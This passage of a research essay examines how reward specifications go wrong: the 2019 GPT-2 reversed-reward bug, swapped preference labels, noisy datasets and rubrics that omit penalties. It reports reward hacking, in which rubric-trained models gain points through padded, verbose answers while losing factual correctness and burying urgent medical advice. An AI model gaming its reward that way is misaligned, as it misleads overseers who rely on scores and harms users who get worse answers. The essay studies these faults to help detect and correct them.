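where ρ(y) is its probability under the original model, r(y) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. The bug changes the exponent to −r(y)/β. Suppose two continuations were equally likely at first, their scores are 1 and −1, and β is 1. Correct training makes the better one e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The bug makes the worse one 7.4 times as likely, and leaves the model just as fluent.

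Labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful. The model with the reversed reward therefore quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest giving labellers something like the cord that any Toyota factory worker can pull to stop the production line. Their suggestion implies that labellers could see the output getting worse. If their ratings were also updating the reward model during the run, as in some of the team's experiments, honest low ratings would have made explicit text even more rewarding.

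This was a coding slip, so it isn't evidence of how often people reverse a relation when translating it. But it shows how far training can amplify a complete reversal. Anyone who read the output could see the fault, but the score that training maximised would have risen as usual.

### How swapped labels change a preference

Unlike a sign flip, which reverses every comparison, swapped labels may reverse only some of them. Suppose raters prefer response X to Y with probability p = 0.8 and swap a share e = 0.1 of the labels at random. The formula given earlier, (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, so the labels still favor X, but by a smaller margin.

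Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first response. The table shows the gap a reward model would learn when p is 0.8.

| Share of labels swapped | Observed preference for X | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | −0.24 |
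| 1 | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The last row shows the result if every rater misreads the question and marks the worse response. The raters would agree with one another exactly as often as before, so checking their consistency would not reveal the mistake.

Random swaps are easier to correct. If q is the observed preference and e is the fraction of labels swapped, the true preference is ½ + (q − ½)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.1, an observed 0.74 becomes 0.8. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method that makes an equivalent correction, and gives most real error rates as between 5% and 20%. The correction fails at 50% because the formula divides by zero.

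Correcting for swapped labels also makes the error worse when the misreading is consistent. A trainer who sees a preference of 0.2 and assumes that 10% of the labels are swapped would adjust it to 0.125, which is further from the truth.

### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in real preference data vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran error-finding software on five public datasets. The software flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP.

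The two highest figures can't be rates of swapped labels. If raters had swapped 48% of the labels in SHP at random, only 4% of the original signal would remain. The method's count for HH-RLHF, 321,600, is exactly twice the number of pairs in that dataset's training set, so the method seems to treat each response separately. If so, the software could flag a mediocre response marked as preferred, even if the other response was worse.

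Disagreement between raters is also a poor measure of error. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model's choices matched the human labels on 68% of 155,577 pairs. Two raters who each independently chose the better response 80% of the time would also agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, even if neither ever marked a box they didn't intend.

Labels for a simulated robot hand look more like a reversal. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the task's true reward and found conflicts in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise, but random swaps can't push the expected rate above 50%. The raters may have judged something other than what the reward measures, such as how smoothly the hand moved, or someone may have recorded the labels backwards. The 55% could also be chance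 if that dataset is small.

One confirmed case came from a scoring bug. In UltraFeedback, the language model GPT-4 scored responses and wrote a critique of each. Staff at the data company Argilla sorted the responses by score and noticed that some with the top score of 10 had highly negative critiques. They soon found hundreds of examples. By then, the developers of the chatbot Zephyr had used these scores for training, as Hugging Face's *Introducing Notus* explains.

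*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that correcting the ratings changes the preferred response in nearly half of UltraFeedback's examples. People found the bug by reading the data months after its release, not because a model trained on it behaved strangely.

Wu also tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. They objected to 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

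The page showed only one response, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. Some may also have noticed the reversal but said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Asking raters to justify their labels still appears to be a weak way to catch reversed ones. The experiment doesn't measure how often raters reverse labels themselves.

### Training on swapped labels

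Wu then trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With 10% swapped, a small model's accuracy at ranking test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, it still ranked more than 61% of the pairs correctly.

The score gaps shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the small model and about 33% for a larger one. This fits the arithmetic above, because random swaps narrow the gap between two scores long before they change which score is higher, and accuracy, the usual measure, depends only on which is higher.

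The damage also depends on which pairs are swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. If raters are most likely to confuse responses of similar quality, their mistakes could do more harm than random swaps at the same rate.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) defines corruption differently, as replacing labels with random ones, which makes its results seem more encouraging. Replacing half of the labels lowered accuracy on a standard test from 84% to 76%, but a random label is right about half the time, so this is comparable to swapping only about a quarter. Replacing all of them lowered accuracy to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

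To see how such errors affect a system's output, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, according to the model trained on the original labels. Yet its own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so someone watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

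None of Wu's models had more than half of its labels swapped, so the experiment did not test a consistent reversal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) covers that case in theory, for a grader that passes or fails each answer. Let J be the probability that the grader passes a correct answer minus the probability that it passes a wrong one. In a simplified model of training, the system improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets steadily worse if J is negative.

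A grader that reverses a share e of its verdicts at random passes correct answers with probability 1 − e and wrong ones with probability e, so

J = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

J is the same factor as in the formula for swapped labels. Its size affects only how fast the system changes, and its sign determines where the system ends up. In theory, a grader that is wrong 40% of the time would eventually train a perfect system, and one that is wrong 60% of the time would train a system that is always wrong. Real training doesn't follow the theory exactly, but the theory explains why running a faulty specification can correct scattered mistakes and amplify consistent ones.

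The same reasoning applies to signs in rubrics. Suppose thousands of rubrics include a criterion for giving emergency advice, and the criterion has the wrong sign in 1.4% of them. That is about the highest rate that the Japanese physicians' corrections to HealthBench suggest. If the system learns one general habit from all the rubrics, the incentive to give the advice is still 97% as strong as intended. A template that put the wrong sign on every copy would reverse the incentive.

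### Rubrics that leave things out

Models trained on rubrics in 2026 did get higher scores for worse answers, but mostly for another reason. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on medical and scientific questions. They used another language model to sort 12,956 rubric items by what each checks. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%.

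| Kind of item | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |

Weighting these changes by their shares gives a gain of about 13.4 points from presence and a loss of less than 0.2 from absence, so the decline barely affects the total.

In a medical training run with an accurate grader, three language models judged the answers. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they worked without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

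Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this problem to what the training rubrics leave out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. The result looks like a reversed preference, but all the weights in these rubrics were positive. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't train a model on rubrics with the missing penalties added.

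*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a different explanation for a similar result. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which says not to bury the referral in verbose text.

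The researchers blame adding up points, because it lets a model make up for a missed decision with easier items. To measure this incentive, they edited answers from the untrained model. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They also retrained the model with the same criteria in groups, where an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. The physicians' score rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Limiting the answers' length raised it only to 27.1.

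The researchers tripled the weight of the most critical criteria, which were 13.5% of the total, and gave no weight to formatting items and duplicates, but the physicians' score stayed about the same, at 25.3. If correcting so many weights makes no visible difference, swapping two of them in a long rubric might not either. A swap could matter much more in a rubric with only two or three criteria.

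Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, used a language model to sort 12,147 rubric failures by cause. In each case, another language model's rubric gave the top score to an answer that lost a blind comparison with a lower-scoring one.

| Fault in the rubric | Share of cases | Relation to reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Missed negative: no criterion penalises wrong or unsafe content | about a third | omission |
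| Ambiguous wording | 29% | mostly unrelated, though a grader may read a criterion backwards |
| Faulty answer key | 14% | similar effect, usually a different cause |
| Missed positive: no criterion rewards something valuable | at most 1% | omission |

In one missed negative, a business report that counted the whole market as the firm's own revenue scored 0.68, while the better answer scored 0.32.

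Faulty answer keys come closest to reversal because correct answers lose points. Dai and colleagues mention that this can happen when a key is wrong, is out of date, or allows only one of several acceptable conventions. Similarly, automatic checkers in mathematics often reject correct answers in an unexpected format, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025).

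A criterion with the wrong sign would probably fall under faulty answer keys, since the classification has no separate category for it. If so, sign errors caused at most 14% of these failures, and probably far fewer. Language models wrote these rubrics, so the figure is weak evidence about human authors.

### Which faults are easy to detect

How easily someone could find a fault depends partly on how many comparisons it reverses. A simple model gives an estimate by assuming that the differences between two answers on each criterion are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If the intended and faulty scores have correlation c, they rank a pair of answers in opposite orders with probability arccos(c)/180°.

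Swapping weights of 3 and 1 gives c = (3×1 + 1×3)/(3² + 1²) = 0.6, so the faulty score reverses 30% of pairs. One wrong sign among 13 equally weighted criteria gives c = 11/13 and reverses 18% of pairs. The last column shows how often each score would agree with raters who pick the intended winner 80% of the time.

| Fault | Pairs in the wrong order | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80% |
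| One wrong sign among 13 criteria | 18% | 69% |
| Weights of 3 and 1 exchanged | 30% | 62% |
| Every sign reversed | 100% | 20% |

A global sign flip is the easiest fault to detect, because ordinary disagreement can't explain an agreement rate of only 20%. Muslimani and colleagues tested a score that compares a reward's ranking with an expert's, and a reversed reward would score close to −1. The 2019 bug lasted a whole training run because nobody made such a comparison while it was running.

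The other two faults could easily be mistaken for noise in the raters' judgments. Swapping two positive weights never reverses more than half of all pairs in this model, however large the ratio between the weights, so agreement would stay above 50%. A single wrong sign is even harder to find if it occurs in only one rubric, because it would have almost no effect on a check that pools thousands of prompts.

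Choosing the pairs deliberately makes both faults easier to find. Exchanged weights are easiest to detect in pairs where the two qualities conflict. The exchange reverses 59% of these pairs, which would lower agreement with the same raters to about 45%. The real difference would probably be smaller, because people may find such pairs harder to judge.

The best test for a single wrong sign is a pair of answers that differ on only one criterion. Dai and colleagues use a similar rule when they repair a rubric. They keep a new positive criterion only if an honest answer meets it and an answer written to exploit the rubric doesn't, and a new negative criterion only if the exploiting answer meets it and the honest one doesn't. A criterion with the wrong sign would normally fail this check. The edits in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* could serve the same purpose for existing criteria, since deleting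 good emergency advice should never raise an answer's score.

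## Language models as translators from preference to reward

Language models now draft many reward functions and rubrics, so people often don't turn their own preferences into numbers. Suppose a designer thinks a serious error is three times as bad as a minor one. If S is the penalty for a serious error and M is the penalty for a minor one, then S = 3M. The designer might state the preference correctly, and the model might still write M = 3S. Or the designer might supply M = 3S, and the model might use it as instructed. In the second case, the model should ideally point out that the equation conflicts with what the designer said earlier and ask which is right.

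### Correct statements that a model mistranslates

No published study appears to have measured how often current models reverse the equation when given new sentences like the students-and-professors one. The original sentence would be a poor test because its correct equation has been in print for decades, and models have probably learned it.

Language models do very well on ordinary word problems. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, five times each. o3, since replaced by newer models, solved all 213 standard problems every time. But most of these problems ask for a number. The college students who wrote the reversed equation 6S = P also got more than 95% of such questions right, so a high score doesn't rule out reversed equations.

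The same models did worse on 39 classic problems that people get wrong when they calculate without thinking about the situation. In one, the task is to work out how many 1-metre planks someone can saw from four 2.5-metre planks. The answer is eight, not ten, because the half-metre leftovers are too short to use. GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to these problems 80% of the time, and Strohmaier and colleagues note that models and students make the same errors on them. Both seem to go straight from the words to a calculation, as in word-order matching, but these errors don't involve swapping two quantities.

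Optimization problems are closer to reward writing, because the model has to turn a description into an objective and constraints for a solver. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the problem required 5B ≥ 2A but a model wrote 5B ≤ 2A. If A is 100, B should be at least 40, but the model's version allows at most 40. A classic reversal would swap the coefficients to give 2B ≥ 5A, which requires B to be at least 250. The model instead kept each coefficient with the right variable and flipped the inequality sign. It made the same mistake in its code, so comparing the code with the equations would not have exposed it.

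GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in 2026, solved 51% of the problems in six such collections without worked examples, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 45%. Most of the failures probably did not involve reversal. In the output of smaller models trained for this work, 15% of the faults were errors in what Wu and colleagues call "relational algebra", and only some of those could have been reversed ratios.

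Other researchers report errors that look more like reversals. According to *OptiMind* (2025), the small model GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly swapped the signs of inflow and outflow in constraints that balance the two. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) reports that the most frequent errors in the Emirati and Jordanian versions were in setting up the problem, such as misreading a proportion or a word like "double". Misreading "double" could mean doubling the wrong quantity, which would be a reversal, or just using the wrong number.

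Most of these mistakes happen before the model writes any code. *SemOPT* (2026) classified 40 errors that remained after a correction procedure and found 28 in the mathematical formulation and three in the code. Students made fewer mistakes when they wrote a program instead of an equation. A model that writes the equations first and then codes them may not get that benefit, because any mistake in the equations carries over into the code.

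### Whether models err like people

Wording influences models as well as people. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, asked six models whether one person's total was more than, less than or equal to another's. Adding the word "equal" to the prompt made some models answer "equal" in up to 94% of the cases where that was wrong, though they rarely made this error without it. Letting the models reason in writing reduced such effects. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and mostly gave one-word answers, so the figures are weak evidence about current models that reason before they answer.

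In everyday causal reasoning, the resemblance between people and models extends to individual questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which did not test problems involving proportions, reports that changing a single word can make both people and models fail on a problem. For 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, the model gemma-4-12b matched individual people's answers about as well as people matched one another's.

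Models would be risky stand-ins for people in estimates of how often designers reverse a ratio. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to imitate students' mistakes and compared the results with more than 74,000 real submissions. All five produced varied errors, but they differed in how closely those errors matched the students'.

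A language model that has learned a fact in one order may fail to retrieve it in the other. This "reversal curse" is a different problem from reversing a preference when turning it into a reward specification. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the curse mainly to the order of the training text, since training on both orders largely removes it.

### Turning a written objective into a reward

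The most direct evidence about rewards comes from *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), which compares two ways of using Gemini 3. In direct prompting, the model reads a description of the task and the objective, then writes the reward function as code. In EARS, the paper's own method, the model chooses between pairs of outcomes and an algorithm works out the weights.

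The three simulated tasks were setting lockdown rules during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two true reward functions. For each function, a model that had seen its formula wrote a very detailed description, including trade-offs. A second description contained only what a careful client might write.

The detailed descriptions allow a small check for reversals in the opposite direction, from formula to words. One of the pandemic rewards is

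−10C − 0.1L − 0.02D

at each step, where C is the share of the population critically ill, L is the strictness of the lockdown from 0 to 1, and D is the number of levels by which the rules have just changed. The model wrote that one more percentage point of critical cases is as bad as the strictest lockdown. That is right, because 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 × 1. The descriptions contain eight unequal trade-offs like this, and all eight have the right direction. When college students had to put A = 7S into words, only 29% succeeded. Eight statements by one model are a small sample, and the designer's task is the other way round, but the model clearly had no general habit of reversing ratios.

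Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then scored the finished rewards on 500 simulated runs, using the agreement score that helped the spacecraft designers. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The table gives averages over three attempts with the detailed descriptions.

| Task | What the true reward covers | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | illness, strictness, changes, needless tightening | −0.14 | 0.32 |
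| Pandemic | illness, strictness, changes | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin | health risk and dose | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic | speed, safe gaps, smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic | speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.21 means the two rewards agree on about 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The detailed description barely helped for that insulin reward, since direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description of the objective. But for the cost of treatment, a description raised the score from −0.20 to 0.84.

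The score of −0.14 doesn't show that the model reversed a ratio. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report which parts of the rewards were wrong, and many other faults could produce such a score. One plausible cause is that the descriptions leave out constants the model needs. The first pandemic reward penalises tightening the rules when less than 0.5% of the population is infected, critically ill or dead, but the description gives the threshold only as infections being "negligible or very low". With no infections, tightening by one level lowers the reward by 10 points, as much as 100 steps of the strictest lockdown. A model that used the wrong threshold could easily rank many runs in the wrong order. The description of the speed-only reward leaves out no constants, and direct prompting got that reward exactly right.

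EARS also did better than direct prompting with most of the ordinary descriptions. On the insulin reward for health risk, it scored 0.85 against 0.27. The clear exception was the traffic reward for speed, gaps and smoothness, where direct prompting scored 0.27 and EARS about zero. The ordinary description calls safety "the absolute baseline", but the true formula gives safe gaps only a tenth of the weight of speed, so someone who followed the description faithfully would give gaps too much weight. This can't fully explain why EARS did worse, because direct prompting used the same description. With three attempts each, some of the difference may be chance.

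Models also have trouble setting the size of rewards, as the human designers did. *Text2Touch* (2025) used models to write rewards for a robot hand that turns objects. An earlier method added a fixed success bonus to each model-written reward, but the rewards varied so widely in scale that no single bonus worked for all of them. The hand succeeded only when the model could scale the bonus, and a penalty for failure, to fit the reward it had written.

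### Why comparing outcomes avoids the equation

In EARS, two copies of the model first discuss the task as client and adviser and write a short list of measurable features. The program then creates hypothetical outcomes by choosing a total for each feature over a whole run. The labeller sees two outcomes that differ in at most two features and judges which is better.

Suppose one imagined pandemic has one more step of the strictest lockdown, and the other has 0.02 more critical illness in total. If w_L and w_C are the penalties per unit, preferring the extra lockdown means that

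0.02w_C > w_L, so w_C > 50w_L.

If the labeller would accept 0.005 more illness to avoid the same lockdown, then 0.005w_C < w_L, so w_C < 200w_L. The two answers place the ratio w_C/w_L between 50 and 200, and the true value is 100. The first answer already rules out the reversed ratio, 1/100. The algorithm keeps choosing pairs whose ranking differs across the remaining possible weights, and the labeller never has to decide which side of an equation the 100 belongs on.

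The totals also show the labeller what happened over the whole run, so the labeller doesn't have to work out how a reward for one step will add up. Many designers of Hungry Thirsty rewards failed to do this.

A labeller can still choose the wrong outcome, and a labelling model can still misread the description. If the model reverses "0.01 more illness is as bad as the strictest lockdown", it will mislabel many pairs consistently. EARS takes a majority vote of three answers for each pair, which helps with occasional slips but not with a consistent misreading. Labelling pairs still has the advantage of using definite numbers, which students handled much better than equations.

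Labels based on the true reward produced better weights. On the harder pandemic reward, EARS scored 0.73 with 2,000 of these labels, compared with 0.32 when a model labelled pairs from the detailed description. This suggests that much of the remaining error came from the labels rather than the features. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the true labels, because the researchers fitted the labelling rule to the same 500 runs they used for scoring.

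No people labelled outcomes in these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can sensibly judge imagined outcomes, some of which could never happen.

### Mistakes that come from the person

A model may keep someone's mistake because it is following instructions. When Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench rubrics for Japan, they told the drafting model, GPT-5.5, to preserve every criterion's points and sign, and not to add, delete, merge or split criteria. It could mark a section for human review. One criterion mistakenly gave −8 points for useful emergency advice, and because of these instructions the error stayed in the draft. They report that a physician noticed it and don't mention the model flagging it.

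The model did flag five cases. One had the conflicting +7 and −10 for changing antidepressant doses, and another had the 10 points for "incorrectly" stating something true. The model had no instructions to look for wrong signs, so it can evidently notice some contradictions unprompted. In four of the five cases, a physician later deleted or revised the flagged criterion. But reviewers traced about 22 problems to the original rubrics, so the model probably flagged only a minority of them.

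A flag also has little effect unless someone acts on it. The first specialist to see the antidepressant rubric accepted the draft despite the flag, and later reviewers resolved the conflict.

Physicians made the decisions about priorities and redundancy, while the model mostly added detail. The model was instructed not to change points or delete anything, so this is not evidence that it would have chosen worse weights.

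Asking a model to check for mistakes may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check and repair its own optimization models, it fixed 7.9% of the wrong ones and broke 6.6% of the right ones, so accuracy hardly changed. A stricter procedure listed each requirement with the sentence it came from, compared the list with the equations and code, and limited what the model could edit. It fixed 29.9% of the wrong ones and broke none of the right ones. The model was checking its own work in both cases, and it may treat a user's formula differently. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models respond to users' factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively.

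A reversed weight is harder to challenge than a factual error, because designers are entitled to unusual preferences. A model given only M = 3S cannot detect that the designer meant the opposite. If it is also given the sentence "a serious error is three times as bad as a minor one", it can work out that the formula deducts 3 points for a minor error and 1 for a serious one, and flag this as a possible mistake. Designers should therefore give a model the original sentence along with the formula, although it is unknown how often current models would flag the mismatch.
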